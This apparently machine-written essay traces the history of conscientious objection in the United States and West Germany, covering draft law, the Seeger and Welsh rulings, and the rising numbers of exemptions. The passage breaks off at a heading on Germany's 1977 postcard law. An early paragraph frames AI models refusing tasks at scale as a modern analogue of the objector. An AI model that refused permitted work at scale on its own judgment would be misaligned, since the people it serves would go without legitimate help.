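# Mass conscientious objection, the end of conscription, and AI refusal at scale

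## What is conscientious objection, and why was it first exempted for a few?

A conscientious objector refuses military service on grounds of conscience and, where the law allows, claims an exemption. The issue comes up mostly under conscription (the draft), in which a state requires a class of citizens, usually young men, to serve in the military. American lawmakers first exempted objectors as a concession to a few small pacifist churches. During the Vietnam War in the United States, and in Germany from the late 1960s to 2011, claims grew until objectors rivalled or outnumbered conscripts on some measures, and both countries stopped drafting. Their experience raises the general question of what happens to a rule made for a few people when many use it.

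The question has recently come up for AI models too. An AI refusal occurs when a model openly declines all or part of a task it has been given. Writers compare this with conscientious objection because the model does not pretend to comply, and the AI company Anthropic uses the term "conscientious objector" for its models. However, a single model holds millions of conversations, so it can repeat a refusal on a scale that no individual objector could reach.

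### How a draft works

A draft begins with registration, in which the state lists everyone liable to serve. Officials then classify each person as available for service, deferred or exempt. They may defer or exempt someone because a family depends on him, for instance. When the army needs men, the draft agency calls up some of those available, usually in an order set by lottery or by age. The last step is induction, when a drafted person formally enters the armed forces.

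An objector normally makes his claim at classification. UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *Background* describes the American rules of 1948, under which a man registered with his local draft board soon after turning eighteen. At nineteen he received a classification questionnaire, and he could support a claim of conscience on a separate Form 150. The timing matters because a man who makes his claim before induction argues it to a civilian board, while one already at an army camp has to argue it with officers who want him to train.

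The United States has drafted nobody since 1973, though it resumed registration in 1980. If Congress brought back the draft, a lottery would set the order of call, starting with men turning 20, and registrants could still file objector claims, as Mountain Citizen explains in *Auto Selective Service registration set to begin by December 2026*. The Selective Service System's *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026) lists an alternative service programme for objectors among the agency's duties if the draft returns. A December 2025 law makes registration automatic, starting in December 2026, according to Military Times' *Automatic registration for US military draft-eligible men to begin in December* (2026). Roll Call reported that opponents complained the change would stop objectors from refusing to register.

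### What objectors refuse

Some conscientious objectors oppose all war, while selective objectors oppose only particular wars. A Catholic who accepts that some wars are just but judges the present one unjust is a selective objector. The American draft statute of the Vietnam years exempted only a person opposed to "participation in war in any form", and the Supreme Court held in *Gillette v. United States* (1971) that these words exclude selective objectors. Haile (2018) argues in *Reconsidering Selective Conscientious Objection* that the courts should revisit that decision. Thomas (1920), in *Conscientious Objectors in America*, used a broader definition than the Court's and counted men whose convictions were against all wars or only the current one.

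Objectors also differ in how much they refuse. Some will join the army as long as they carry no weapon, and in the Second World War American draft boards put these men in class 1-A-O, for duties such as driving ambulances. Others, whom the boards put in class 4-E, will not enter the army at all but accept alternative service, civilian work that the state requires in place of military service. Absolutists refuse every form of service, including civilian work, and many have gone to prison for it.

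Draft evasion differs from all of these. An evader hides, fails to register or otherwise avoids the call without claiming any right to exemption, and his reasons may have nothing to do with conscience. An estimated 300,000 American men never registered in the First World War, according to 1914-1918-online's *Conscientious Objectors* (2014), an entry in a scholarly encyclopedia of the war. In practice, the distinction is not always clear. Thomas thought that a considerable number of the men who refused to register were objectors, and no official count of objectors includes them.

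### Why the colonies exempted pacifists

The American colonies relied on militias for defence, and every colony except Quaker Pennsylvania required able-bodied male property owners to serve. Quakers, Mennonites and other pacifist Protestants, who began to arrive in large numbers in the second half of the seventeenth century, refused to serve. *How Conscientious Objectors Killed the Draft* (Raley, 2020) describes how colonial governments at first fined them, jailed them and confiscated their property, then gradually accommodated them. According to Haile, Massachusetts gave objectors legal protection as early as 1661, and Rhode Island did so in 1673.

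The legislators' reasons were largely practical. The pacifists were productive and otherwise law-abiding, and the colonies were competing for such immigrants. Force also did not work on them. During the French and Indian War, the governor of Virginia told Colonel George Washington to hold Quakers on bread and water until they agreed to fight. Washington declined, and reported that they "choose rather to be whipped to death than bear arms". During the Revolutionary War, three men gave a North Carolina objector forty lashes for refusing to enter the militia, but such punishments did not change the sects' minds.

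A colony therefore lost very little by exempting these people. They would not have fought anyway, and the exemption kept their farms and workshops running. This reasoning holds only for people who would have refused even under punishment. If an exemption also attracts men who would otherwise have served, the militia loses soldiers, and much of the later argument about numbers depends on how many such men there are.

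Raley notes that most legislatures treated the exemption as an indulgence towards eccentric sects and often charged for it. Under Pennsylvania's 1776 constitution, nobody with a conscientious scruple against bearing arms could be compelled to do so "if he will pay such equivalent". Many Quakers refused to pay because the money hired another man to fight in their place.

### Scott's warning and Madison's lost clause

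In June 1789 James Madison proposed adding the exemption to the federal Constitution. His draft of what became the Second Amendment, on the right to keep and bear arms, ended with a clause that no one "religiously scrupulous of bearing arms" could be made to serve in person. *Documents on the First Congress Debate on Arms and Militia*, a collection of the surviving records, shows that the House of Representatives was uneasy about the clause. James Jackson of Georgia thought it unjust for some people to defend the rest for nothing, and wanted objectors to pay. Roger Sherman answered that many of them would rather die than pay. Egbert Benson of New York moved to strike the clause altogether. He argued that exemption was not a natural right and that a constitutional guarantee would let judges question every regulation of the militia, so he preferred to trust future legislatures to grant it.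 His motion failed by 22 votes to 24.

Three days later, on 20 August, Thomas Scott of Pennsylvania raised the objection for which people now remember the debate. Under the clause, he said, the government could demand neither service nor payment from objectors, so it could never depend on its militia and would have to fall back on a standing army. He had no quarrel with the existing sects but worried about people without religion. Others had said that religion was in decline, and Scott thought this helped his case, because once religion was gone "persons will more generally have recourse to these pretexts to get excused". Elias Boudinot replied that there was neither justice nor military value in compelling honest men who would rather die than use their weapons.

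The House kept the clause, limited it to service "in person", and passed it on 24 August. The Senate struck it out. The documents list the deletion among the Senate's amendments of 9 September, although Raley writes that the clause died in a committee. The Senate debated in secret, so its reasons are unknown. Haile reports two guesses by later commentators: that Congress considered the right implicit in other amendments, or that it meant to leave in place state laws that protected objectors better.

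The argument resumed in December 1790 over a militia bill. Jackson asked how anyone would know who was really scrupulous when no tribunal existed to test it. He said, in the debate reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 15*, that nearly every man would claim to have scruples if the government took men at their word. Madison replied, in *Speech in Congress on Religious Exemptions from Militia Duty*, that not one American in a thousand would fake a religious principle to escape an honourable duty. He added that trying to force the real pacifists to serve would only expose the government's weakness, so Congress might as well "make a virtue of this necessity".

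Raley calls Scott's prediction "startlingly prescient" given what happened during the Vietnam War, and it did forecast the numbers better than Madison's. But Scott assumed that a man without religion who claimed a scruple must be pretending, and a rise in claims does not by itself show that. The rise could equally come from people who sincerely object to killing and have no church, a group neither he nor Madison discussed.

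### Church membership as a conscience test

For more than a century, the law used church membership to answer Jackson's question. Officials who could check a list of members had little need for a conscience test, which is a hearing or written examination to decide whether an objector's claim is sincere and falls within the law. A man who had belonged to a Quaker meeting for years before the war had plainly not joined to escape it. The size of the pacifist churches also limited the number of claims.

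The states handled exemptions until the Civil War, when both sides made church membership a condition of exemption in national law. The Confederate act of October 1862 named the Quakers, Dunkards, Nazarenes and Mennonites, required "regular membership", and made each man provide a substitute or pay a $500 tax. The Union's first draft law, of 1863, contained no clause for objectors, though any drafted man could send a substitute or pay up to $300. After Quaker lobbying, Congress added a clause in February 1864 for members of denominations whose articles of faith forbade them to bear arms. They had to work in hospitals, care for freed slaves, or pay $300 for sick and wounded soldiers. The clause also required evidence that a man's conduct had been "uniformly consistent" with his declaration. Haile identifies this requirement as the start of the individual inquiry into sincerity that later drafts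 relied on.

The draft law of 1917 no longer let men avoid service by sending a substitute or paying, but it still based exemption on religious membership. It exempted from combat the members of any "well-recognized religious sect or organization at present organized and existing" whose creed forbade war. The words "at present" excluded any sect founded later to avoid the draft.

Boards in the same draft also deferred men whose wives or children depended on them, and a man could marry at short notice. By May 1918 officials estimated that about 167,000 men had won deferments by marrying after the draft law passed. In June the government responded by disregarding most of these marriages unless there was a child. Scott was therefore right that an easy exemption draws people in. This had not happened with the pacifist churches' exemption, partly because it was hard to qualify for quickly.

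But church membership was a crude measure of conscience. Sherman had pointed out in 1789 that some Quakers would fight despite their church's teaching. The test also excluded pacifists who were Methodist or Catholic, or who had no church. Raley argues that a federal exemption limited to particular churches probably violated the First Amendment's ban on laws establishing a religion, although the Supreme Court dismissed that claim in a single sentence in 1918. President Woodrow Wilson loosened the rule in March 1918 by ordering the army to recognise men who had personal scruples against war but no certificate of church membership.

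### How rare objection was in the two world wars

The usual measure of how common objection became is the number of exemptions granted to objectors per 100 men inducted. It was about 0.14 in the First World War and 0.15 in the Second. Because the men inducted do not include the exempted objectors, the figure can exceed 100, as it did in 1972. UNO Digital Humanities Projects' *Prosecutions and Conviction Rates* wrongly describes it as the percentage of inductees who received objector status.

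The ratio of objectors to draftees in the First World War depends heavily on whom one counts. The draft took 2.8 million men, according to Geheran, in *Selective Service Act*. Thomas cites a War Department statement of June 1919 that 3,989 men claimed exemption at camp, which is 0.14 per 100 men drafted. But that counts only the men who held out. Some 65,000 had claimed objector status, by 1914-1918-online's count, and local boards had recognised about 20,000, whom the army sent to training camps. Hazing and humiliation there led 16,000 of them to take up arms. Counting everyone the boards recognised would raise the ratio to about 0.7 per 100, and counting every claim would raise it to 2.3.

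Even among the holdouts, most were not absolutists. Swarthmore College's *World War I Conscientious Objector Database* gives a breakdown of the 3,989 from an unofficial source: 1,300 accepted noncombatant service, 1,200 went to work on farms, 99 did reconstruction work in Europe, 940 stayed in the camps until discharge, and 450 went to prison. The encyclopedia entry's figure of about 4,000 men imprisoned for refusing any part in the war therefore looks like a mistake.

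For the Second World War, a ratio of 0.15 exemptions per 100 inductions implies about 15,000 exemptions, since the army drafted somewhat over 10 million men. National WWII Museum's *Alternative Service* estimates that 43,000 men registered as objectors. About 25,000 of them served in the forces without weapons, 12,000 did civilian work and 6,000 went to jail. Friends Journal's *U.S. Conscientious Objectors in World War II* says the boards classified 37,000 men as objectors, or 0.37 per 100 inductions, and adds that nobody knows the true total. The 0.15 ratio thus seems to cover mainly the men in civilian service. That is defensible, because the unarmed soldiers were inducted and so already count in the ratio's denominator. But the two wartime figures therefore count different groups, and they are close partly by luck.

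Objection was rare by any of these counts, and it did not surge when Congress relaxed the rule. The draft law of 1940 dropped the membership requirement and exempted anyone who opposed all war "by reason of religious training and belief". Raley suspects that Congress still had the pacifist churches in mind, and according to the museum's account, a successful applicant usually had to belong to one. But even counting unsuccessful claims, there were only about 0.4 claims per 100 inductions, compared with 2.3 in the previous war under a stricter law.

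## How did objection become common in the United States during the Vietnam War?

Objector exemptions rose from about 0.15 per 100 inductions in the Second World War to about 131 in 1972. By then the Supreme Court had twice widened the legal definition of an objector, and many more men were applying, often with the help of counsellors who knew the new rules better than the draft boards did. But the army was drafting far fewer men in 1972 than at the height of the Vietnam War, which alone would have raised the ratio.

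### The "Supreme Being" clause of 1948

Federal courts disagreed about what counted as "religious training and belief" under the 1940 draft law. Raley describes the two main cases. In *United States v. Kauten* (1943), an appeals court suggested that a man could qualify if he followed "an inward mentor, call it conscience or God". In *Berman v. United States* (1946), another appeals court rejected a socialist's claim. It accepted that he lived by his philosophy, but held that a philosophy without a deity was not a religion.

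In 1948, Congress wrote a new draft law that defined religious training and belief as "belief in a relation to a Supreme Being" that involved duties higher than any owed to other people. The law excluded "essentially political, sociological, or philosophical views or a merely personal moral code". The Senate committee's report cited *Berman*, which suggests that Congress sided with the stricter court. But the same report described the section as re-enacting substantially the same provisions as the 1940 law, which did not mention a deity. The Supreme Court later relied heavily on that description.

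On a plain reading, the 1948 clause now required a man to believe in something like God. It excluded agnostics, atheists, and anyone whose pacifism came from moral philosophy, and it made nobody newly eligible. Many of the excluded men never applied because they knew they didn't meet the criteria.

### United States v. Seeger (1965)

Daniel Seeger grew up in a devout Catholic home and later left the faith. He studied Quaker beliefs and gave his spare time to the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker relief and peace organisation. When he claimed exemption in 1957, he declined to answer yes or no when asked whether he believed in a Supreme Being. Instead, he professed a "belief in and devotion to goodness and virtue for their own sakes", and cited Plato, Aristotle and Spinoza. Officials accepted that he was sincere but refused the exemption solely because his belief did not involve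 a Supreme Being. A court then convicted him of refusing induction.

The Supreme Court heard his case together with two others. In one, a man named Jakobson believed in "Godness", which he described as the ultimate cause of the universe, and thought people reached it through their relations with mankind. In the other, Forest Peter held that taking a life violated his moral code. When officials asked whether he believed in a Supreme Being, he supposed it could be called that, but added, "These just do not happen to be the words I use."

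The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for all three men in *United States v. Seeger* (1965). Justice Tom Clark, who wrote the opinion, pointed out that Congress had borrowed its definition of religion from an earlier judicial opinion but had replaced "God" with "Supreme Being". He took this as a sign that Congress wanted a broader category. He also relied on the Senate report's statement that little had changed since 1940. He thought Congress had cited *Berman* in the report for its view that politics and philosophy were not religion.

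Under Clark's test, a sincere and meaningful belief qualified a man for exemption if it occupied in his life "a place parallel to that filled by the God" of people who plainly qualified. Draft boards could ask only whether the man really held the belief and whether it was religious "in his own scheme of things", not whether it was true, and they could not reject it because they found it incomprehensible. The Court also narrowed the exclusion for a "merely personal moral code" to codes that were the sole basis of a man's objection and had no relation to a Supreme Being.

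The decision opened the exemption to agnostics like Seeger and to men with unconventional ideas of God. An applicant still had to oppose all war and persuade a board that he was sincere, so Raley's claim that even the haziest spirituality would now do goes too far. The Court expressly declined to decide whether atheists qualified, since none of the three men claimed to be one.

The Court's reading of the statute was strained. Congress had no obvious reason to add the words "Supreme Being" if it merely wanted to repeat the 1940 law. Justice John Harlan, who joined the opinion in 1965, later made this point and admitted that he had been wrong to join. But the Court had a motive for reading the clause broadly. A law that favoured believers in God over other objectors might well violate the First Amendment's ban on establishing a religion, and the broad reading let the Court avoid deciding that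 question.

### The amendment of 1967

In 1967, Congress tried to undo *Seeger* by deleting the words "Supreme Being" from the law. The Court had built its broad test on that phrase, so the theory was that without it, draft boards could return to an ordinary understanding of religion. One congressman called this going back to "the oldtime religion". Although the phrase had been the main restriction in the law, the military had advised Congress, according to Raley, that after *Seeger* everyone would have to understand the deletion as an attempt to narrow the standard.

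The amended law still required "religious training and belief" and still excluded political, sociological and philosophical views and purely personal moral codes. As Congress understood it, the change should have made nobody newly eligible and should have disqualified some people who had benefited from *Seeger*. But the text no longer explicitly required belief in a deity. To exclude nonbelievers, Congress would have done better to add a clear definition than to remove one and rely on judges to infer what it meant.

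### Welsh v. United States (1970)

Elliott Welsh, like Seeger, had grown up in a religious home, but he insisted much more strongly that his objection was not religious. The application form had a printed statement that the applicant objected because of "my religious training and belief", and Welsh crossed out "my religious training and" before he signed. He attributed his views to reading in history and sociology. He wrote, "I believe that human life is valuable in and of itself," and said he would therefore not injure or kill another person. He also complained that the military wasted resources and that the country was failing to face political realities. The government conceded that he held his beliefs as strongly as religious people hold theirs, but a judge sentenced him to three years in prison for refusing induction.

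The Supreme Court reversed Welsh's conviction in June 1970, by five votes to three according to Ballotpedia's *Welsh v. United States*. Only four of the five agreed on the reasoning, which Justice Hugo Black set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Welsh v. United States* (1970). He wrote that purely ethical or moral beliefs count as religious if they impose a duty of conscience never to take part in war and are held as strongly as a traditional faith. Welsh's own description of his beliefs was not decisive, because few applicants knew how broadly the Court used the word "religious". His political opinions did not disqualify him either, because Black excluded only people whose beliefs were not deeply held and people whose objection rested solely on policy, pragmatism or expediency.

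Harlan cast the fifth vote but rejected this reasoning. He thought Congress had obviously meant religion in the conventional sense, and compared Black's reading to "an Alice-in-Wonderland world where words have no meaning". But he also thought that a law exempting religious pacifists and jailing secular ones violated the First Amendment. The Court could fix this by abolishing the exemption or extending it, and Harlan preferred to extend it because Congress had protected objectors for so long. His argument is more candid than Black's, but if he was right, Congress could not restore the old line between believers and nonbelievers by redrafting the law. A Congress that disliked *Welsh* would have had to repeal the exemption for everyone.

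*Welsh* arose under the 1948 text, although Raley treats it as a test of the 1967 amendment. Welsh applied in 1964 and was sentenced in 1966. Black's opinion quotes the old "Supreme Being" definition as the governing law and mentions the amendment only in a footnote. His reasoning still applied easily to the amended law, which had kept the phrase he was interpreting.

After *Welsh*, an objector needed no religion at all. The Court soon summarised the requirements in *Clay v. United States*. A man had to sincerely oppose war in any form, on moral, ethical or religious grounds. Selective objectors still did not qualify, as the Court confirmed in *Gillette*. Draft boards now had little left to check except sincerity. A board could verify that a man was a Mennonite or ask whether he believed in God, but it had no comparable way to establish how deeply he held an ethical principle.

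### Draft boards without instructions

Many boards were slow to apply the new rules, and some may not have known them. Curtis Tarr, who directed Selective Service in the early 1970s, recalled in a memoir that the agency never published instructions to its boards after *Seeger*. Raley suspects that the agency deliberately avoided drawing attention to the decision. It had some reason to do so, because an advisory panel under General Mark Clark had warned in 1966–67 that *Seeger* would produce more and more unjustified claims.

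The Presidential Clemency Board's *Final Report* (1975) shows the effects. President Gerald Ford had set up the board to consider pardons for men who had broken draft or military law, and its staff surveyed the files of 472 civilian applicants. One man had asked his draft board for an objector form, which came with a note saying that only members of pacifist religions could qualify. He did not return the form. Another gave up on the form because of its religious wording, asked for a new one after *Welsh*, and received an identical copy. A third never applied because he believed that the Supreme Court required an orthodox belief in God.

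A third of the men in the survey had broken the law at least partly out of ethical or moral opposition to all war. Of these men, only 11 percent took any step towards claiming an exemption, 8 percent filed a claim, and almost none succeeded. The sample is skewed because it leaves out everyone whose draft board readily granted an exemption, and the Clemency Board usually accepted the men's accounts at face value. Still, the survey suggests that the official numbers of objectors understated how many men would have qualified under the law as the Court had interpreted it.

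Selective Service remained slow to revise its forms and guidelines after *Welsh*. In December 1971, a year and a half after the decision, it withdrew a revised objector form along with other proposed changes to the draft rules. The Harvard Crimson's *Selective Service Halts CO Form* (1971) quotes an agency spokesman who did not know when a new form would be ready. Raley writes that revised guidelines reached the boards in 1972. The agency also issued an 11-page pamphlet that year, *Conscientious objectors, what conscientious objection is all about* (1972).

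### Counsellors and appeals

The American Civil Liberties Union, the American Jewish Congress, the American Ethical Union and the American Humanist Association helped to widen the law by filing briefs supporting Seeger. The Central Committee for Conscientious Objectors, which advised men whether or not they belonged to a church, then taught applicants how to use the decision. In its 1968 handbook, it urged them to "take full advantage of the opportunity". It told atheists that the Court had not ruled against them, and advised them to write about what they believed rather than what they rejected. In 1969 the World Without War Council in Berkeley also published a 90-page guide to appearing in person before a draft board.

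It is hard to say how many claims this advice produced. Good counselling would help sincere men who could not express themselves on a form designed for churchgoers, but it would also teach insincere men the right phrases, and a draft board could not easily tell the two apart from the finished application. Not everyone had a counsellor. The Clemency Board found that very few of its applicants had hired lawyers, and that some relied on draft-resistance organisations while others asked friends, relatives or the clerk at the draft board.

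Appeals against draft classifications rose from 4 per 1,000 classifications in 1965 to 102 per 1,000 in 1969. These figures include appeals from men who wanted to keep a student deferment or had a medical complaint, though Raley presents the rise as a result of *Seeger*. The whole rise came before *Welsh*. The war had also made a man's classification matter much more, since army inductions rose from 112,386 in 1964 to 382,010 in 1966, according to Selective Service System figures.

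The rules also rewarded persistence. A man who lost before his local board could appeal to a state board, and if he brought new evidence strong enough to reopen his case, he regained all his rights of appeal. Appealing could also help him if he later ended up in court. In one case in the Clemency Board's files, a judge thought that a draft board had acted improperly but convicted the defendant anyway because he had never appealed the board's decision.

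Another of the Clemency Board's cases shows how much work one man could create. He lost his student deferment in 1969 and appealed unsuccessfully three times. He then applied as an objector and was refused, and was refused again after appearing before the state director of Selective Service. After one more failed appeal, his draft board ordered him to report. A day after the reporting date, he asked for a postponement because his wife was pregnant, and he got nine months. He next offered to do civilian work, which the board refused, and after the birth he took his family to Canada. By then Selective Service had handled at least eight requests and appeals from him without inducting him.

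By 1971 the Selective Service System was receiving far more appeals than it could process, according to Robert Seeley, who directed the Central Committee for Conscientious Objectors during the war. That year Congress guaranteed registrants a personal appearance before their boards when they appealed. Until then, boards had decided some cases on paper alone, according to the Selective Service System's *Changes From Vietnam to Now*. The guarantee was fairer to registrants, especially since their sincerity had become the main issue, but hearings took longer than reading files.

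### Prosecutions that failed

Draft cases also burdened the federal courts. *Judicial Review in Selective Service Cases* (Beytagh, 1972) estimates that draft prosecutions made up about a tenth of all criminal cases begun in federal courts in fiscal year 1970. That year ended two weeks after *Welsh*, so the decision cannot have caused the burden. According to UNO Digital Humanities Projects, the Justice Department received referrals for 210,000 suspected violations during the war, but only a little over 20,000 led to indictments.

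From 1970 until the draft ended, acquittals in draft cases outnumbered convictions. Raley credits *Welsh*, which he calls a "silver-bullet defense". The legal mechanism behind his claim did exist. A judge could not reweigh a draft board's evidence, and could overturn a classification only if it had no basis in fact. Before 1965, a man's failure to profess belief in a Supreme Being provided that basis. Afterwards, the government needed another one, usually insincerity.

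Draft boards that gave no reasons were especially likely to have their decisions overturned in court. In Jakobson's case, a hearing officer had found that his objection was a personal moral code and that he was insincere, and the appeal board rejected his claim without saying which finding it accepted. The first ground was legally wrong and the second might have been valid, so the appeals court could not tell whether the rejection was lawful and ordered the indictment dismissed. Several men in the Clemency Board's files also complained that their boards had given no reasons.

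But *Welsh* probably does not explain the whole change. The decision came in the middle of 1970, so defendants could use it for only half of the first year in which acquittals outnumbered convictions. Many also failed to use it. Courts had convicted only 13 percent of the Clemency Board's civilian applicants before *Welsh*, yet 74 percent pleaded guilty. This sample cannot show how often the defence worked, because men who were acquitted did not need a pardon, but it does show that the new rule did not protect objectors automatically, even in court.

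### Taking the ratio apart

Multiplying the ratio of exemptions to inductions by Selective Service's induction figures gives the number of exemptions it implies for each year.

| Year | Exemptions per 100 inductions | Inductions | Implied exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 6.10 | 382,010 | 23,300 |
| 1967 | 8.11 | 228,263 | 18,500 |
| 1968 | 8.50 | 296,406 | 25,200 |
| 1969 | 13.45 | 283,586 | 38,100 |
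| 1970 | 25.55 | 162,746 | 41,600 |
| 1971 | 42.62 | 94,092 | 40,100 |
| 1972 | 130.72 | 49,514 | 64,700 |
| 1973 | 73.30 | 646 | 470 |

The ratio of exemptions to inductions rose about 21-fold between 1966 and 1972. Exemptions rose about 2.8-fold, while inductions fell by a factor of about 7.7. On a logarithmic scale, which suits changes that multiply together, the fall in inductions accounts for two-thirds of the rise. If the army had inducted as many men in 1972 as in 1966 (382,010), the same number of exemptions would have produced a ratio of about 17 per 100 inductions. That is still high by the standards of the world wars, but far below the point at which objectors outnumber conscripts. The 1973 ratio means very little, since the army inducted only 646 men that year.

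The growth in objection was still real. Men apply for exemption mostly because they fear being called up, so claims should fall when the army needs fewer men. That seems to have happened in 1967, when inductions dropped by 40 percent and exemptions by about 20 percent. But after 1968, exemptions rose while inductions fell. Some of the later exemptions may have come from a backlog of claims men had filed when the risk was higher, but men at risk of the draft were clearly using the exemption more than before.

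The yearly figures also complicate the claim that the Court's decisions drove the increase in exemptions. Raley, who argues that objectors brought down the draft, notes that the 1966 ratio was already 40 times that of the Second World War, and attributes the increase to *Seeger*. But his comparison skips two decades, including the Korean War, so it cannot isolate the effect of a decision made in 1965. Implied exemptions barely grew between 1966 and 1968, then rose by about half in 1969, when neither the Court nor Congress had just changed the rule. The war's growing unpopularity could explain that rise, as could counsellors gradually spreading knowledge of *Seeger*. Exemptions were nearly flat in the first eighteen months after *Welsh*, then rose by about 60 percent in 1972, once the boards had their new guidelines. On these figures, what boards and registrants knew about the law mattered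 at least as much as the date of a ruling.

### Doubtful totals

The War Horse, a news outlet that covers the military, and Roos, writing for History.com, both give a figure of about 61,000 objector deferments in 1971, but the ratio implies only about 40,000. The difference matters for judging *Welsh*, because 61,000 exemptions would mean the surge began in 1971, the year after the decision, rather than in 1972. The higher figure may include men who agreed to serve in the army without weapons, or it may cover a different twelve months. Both numbers need checking against the Selective Service System's twice-yearly reports to Congress, including its *Semiannual report of Director of Selective Service* (1971), which covers the first half of that year.

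Sources also disagree about the total for the war. The War Horse and Roos both put it at 170,000, while Raley, citing the historian John Chambers, gives that number for 1965–1970 alone. The implied exemptions for 1966–1970 add up to about 147,000, which fits Raley's dates fairly well. Those for 1966–1973 add up to about 252,000, far more than the 170,000 that The War Horse and Roos give for the whole war.

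One possible reason is that the ratio counts everyone who held objector status in a given year, so the same man appears in several years. Some evidence for this is that about 400 objectors a month started civilian service in 1966, or roughly 4,800 a year, while the ratio implies 23,300 exemptions. Some of the other exempted men may have been waiting for a work assignment.

The most dramatic figure, and the least reliable, is Seeley's claim that Selective Service received 100,000 objector applications in the first month after *Welsh*. PBS puts the total for the whole of the Second World War at 70,000 applicants, about half of whom succeeded. Seeley was well placed to know about a surge, but he led an organisation that had campaigned for objectors, and he believed that *Welsh* had arguably crippled the draft. His figure is also hard to reconcile with the roughly 40,000 exemptions that the ratio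 implies for 1970 and again for 1971. If 100,000 men did apply in a month, boards must have rejected most of their claims or left them undecided for a long time.

There is even less information about who the new objectors were. Quaker Voice reports that by 1972 the vast majority of applicants were either nonreligious or members of churches that were not pacifist. This is plausible given the Court's rulings, but confirming it would require the draft boards' own records.

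Objection increased even on the lowest reading of these disputed figures, which is 170,000 exemptions over the whole war. With 1,857,304 inductions, that is about 9 exemptions per 100 inductions, some sixty times the usual ratio for the Second World War and about 25 times the broader ratio of 0.37 per 100.

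## How did objection become ordinary in West Germany?

West Germany's 1949 constitution gave everyone a right to refuse armed service on grounds of conscience, seven years before the country had a draft. Unlike the United States, West Germany never had to remove a religious restriction. Few men used the right until 1968, but by the early 1990s more than 100,000 a year were claiming it.

### Article 4(3) of the Basic Law

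Germany once had exemptions of the older kind. Prussia freed its Mennonites from service in 1780 in return for 5,000 talers a year, according to Kuhlmann and Lippert (1991) in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung und Zivildienst in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland*, a paper from the armed forces' social research institute. The Nazi state ended all such tolerance and made refusal punishable by death. Bernhard estimates in *Kriegsdienstverweigerung per Postkarte*, a history of a failed reform of the 1970s, that the regime probably executed several thousand soldiers for refusing to bear arms.

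Under Article 4(3) of the new constitution, the Basic Law, nobody may be forced against his conscience into armed war service. No other country had such a clause in its constitution at the time. The drafters argued hard over it, and even the Social Democrats among them wanted to keep shirkers from using it. Theodor Heuss, a liberal delegate, warned of a "mass wearing-out of conscience", much as Thomas Scott had warned the American Congress in 1789.

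The law that introduced conscription in 1956 limited the right of conscientious objection to men who rejected every use of weapons. The courts accepted religious, ethical and humanitarian grounds. Political opinions were not enough by themselves, although the courts accepted that they could develop into a decision of conscience. A man who objected only to a particular enemy, weapon or kind of war did not qualify. The German rule of the 1950s therefore closely resembled the one that American courts reached after *Welsh*, which also excluded selective objectors.

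### The hearings

An applicant first sent a written explanation to his district recruiting office. He then appeared at a closed hearing before a panel of four. A lawyer from the Defence Ministry chaired the panel but had no vote, and the three lay members decided by majority. If they refused him, he could appeal to a second panel, also under the ministry, and then to an administrative court. He bore the burden of proof throughout.

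The panels were supposed to examine each man's own reasons, but their chairmen soon developed standard questions. In the best-known kind, the applicant had to say whether he would shoot down a bomber pilot who was about to kill 5,000 people. The Federal Administrative Court had ruled such questions improper, and they were useless as a test because objectors' associations circulated standard answers. Many applicants compared the hearings to cross-examinations, in which the panel repeated a question in different forms until it found a contradiction or gave up.

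Gerhard Meyer-Hentschel, a judge who belonged to the conservative Christian Democrats, concluded in 1975 that proving a man's conscience was extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. A panel had almost no evidence except what the applicant told it, so he thought the result often depended on chance. His view carried weight because his party was defending the hearings.

Accounts differ on how strict the panels were. Bernhard counts about 140,000 final decisions between 1957 and 1974, roughly three-quarters of them in the applicant's favour. But Kuhlmann and Lippert write that the share of applicants who won recognition fell from 90 percent in 1963 to less than half in 1970, and stayed at about that level until 1983. A large backlog of undecided applications could explain the difference, because it would lower the share of applicants recognised but not the share of decisions in their favour.

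The army called up men whom the panels had wrongly rejected, and those who still refused to take a weapon faced arrest and sometimes a criminal conviction. In 1974 objectors' associations estimated that several hundred such men were in army cells and prisons, although they could document only a few dozen. According to Bernhard, two soldiers killed themselves after being rejected, one in 1972 and one in 1974, and 30 more attempted suicide.

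### The jump of 1968

Between 1959 and 1967, applications for conscientious objector status ranged from about 3,000 to just under 6,000 a year, according to a federal government report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 1985). Applications doubled in 1968, from 5,963 to 11,952, then passed 27,000 in 1971 and reached 35,192 in 1973. The law on who qualified had not changed, so a wider legal definition cannot explain this increase, though it might explain the American one.

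Kuhlmann and Lippert attribute the increase to public debate about the Vietnam War and the student-led protest movement. Bernhard gives more weight to a broader change in values from the mid-1960s, as West Germans came to care less about duty and obedience and more about personal freedom. The timing partly supports both accounts. The protests of 1968 could make applications double within a single year, which a slow change in values would not. But the protest movement and the Vietnam War had ended by 1976, when about 41,000 men applied, so something more lasting must have sustained the numbers.

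Critics also began to attack the hearings. Until the mid-1960s, the objectors' associations had wanted to improve the procedure and had been fairly relieved that it followed legal rules. In 1966 the writer Heinz Liepman argued in a short book that the state was using the hearings to undermine a basic right. Within three months, 30,000 copies were printed, and that May the main objectors' association, with about 10,000 members, called for the hearings to end.

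The new applicants were unusually well educated. In 1972 students and pupils at academic secondary schools made up half of all applicants but only 15 to 20 percent of their age group. Critics called objection the "basic right of school-leavers with the *Abitur*", the certificate that qualifies Germans for university. The hearings increased the imbalance. One study found that recognised objectors differed from other applicants only in being more educated, intelligent and eloquent.

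Evidence on objectors' motives is harder to interpret. In one analysis of applications, 58 percent gave ethical reasons, 18 percent religious, 13 percent personal and 10 percent political, but these shares probably understate political motives because applicants knew which reasons the panels accepted. Another study classified recognised objectors by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning. Nearly half argued from general principles about the social contract, but about 16 percent reasoned mainly from self-interest. Kuhlmann and Lippert infer that some men had feigned higher moral principles at their hearings. That seems likely, although a man who reasons crudely about moral dilemmas can still be sincerely unwilling to kill.

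### A backlog that rewarded applying

The government did not add enough panels to keep up with the applications. By 1972 one regional office of the military administration was reporting that it could no longer clear its pending cases, even with all available staff. The administrative courts were overloaded too, which delayed other citizens' cases. The president of one court complained in 1974 that the average hearing lasted just under an hour, too short to take evidence properly.

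The hearings were supposed to deter insincere applicants, but the delays gave men a new reason to apply. A man with a pending application could finish his studies before serving. If the case dragged on until he was past 28, the usual age limit for call-up, he might avoid both military and civilian service. By the end of 1983, about 101,000 applications were awaiting a final decision.

### The postcard law of 1977

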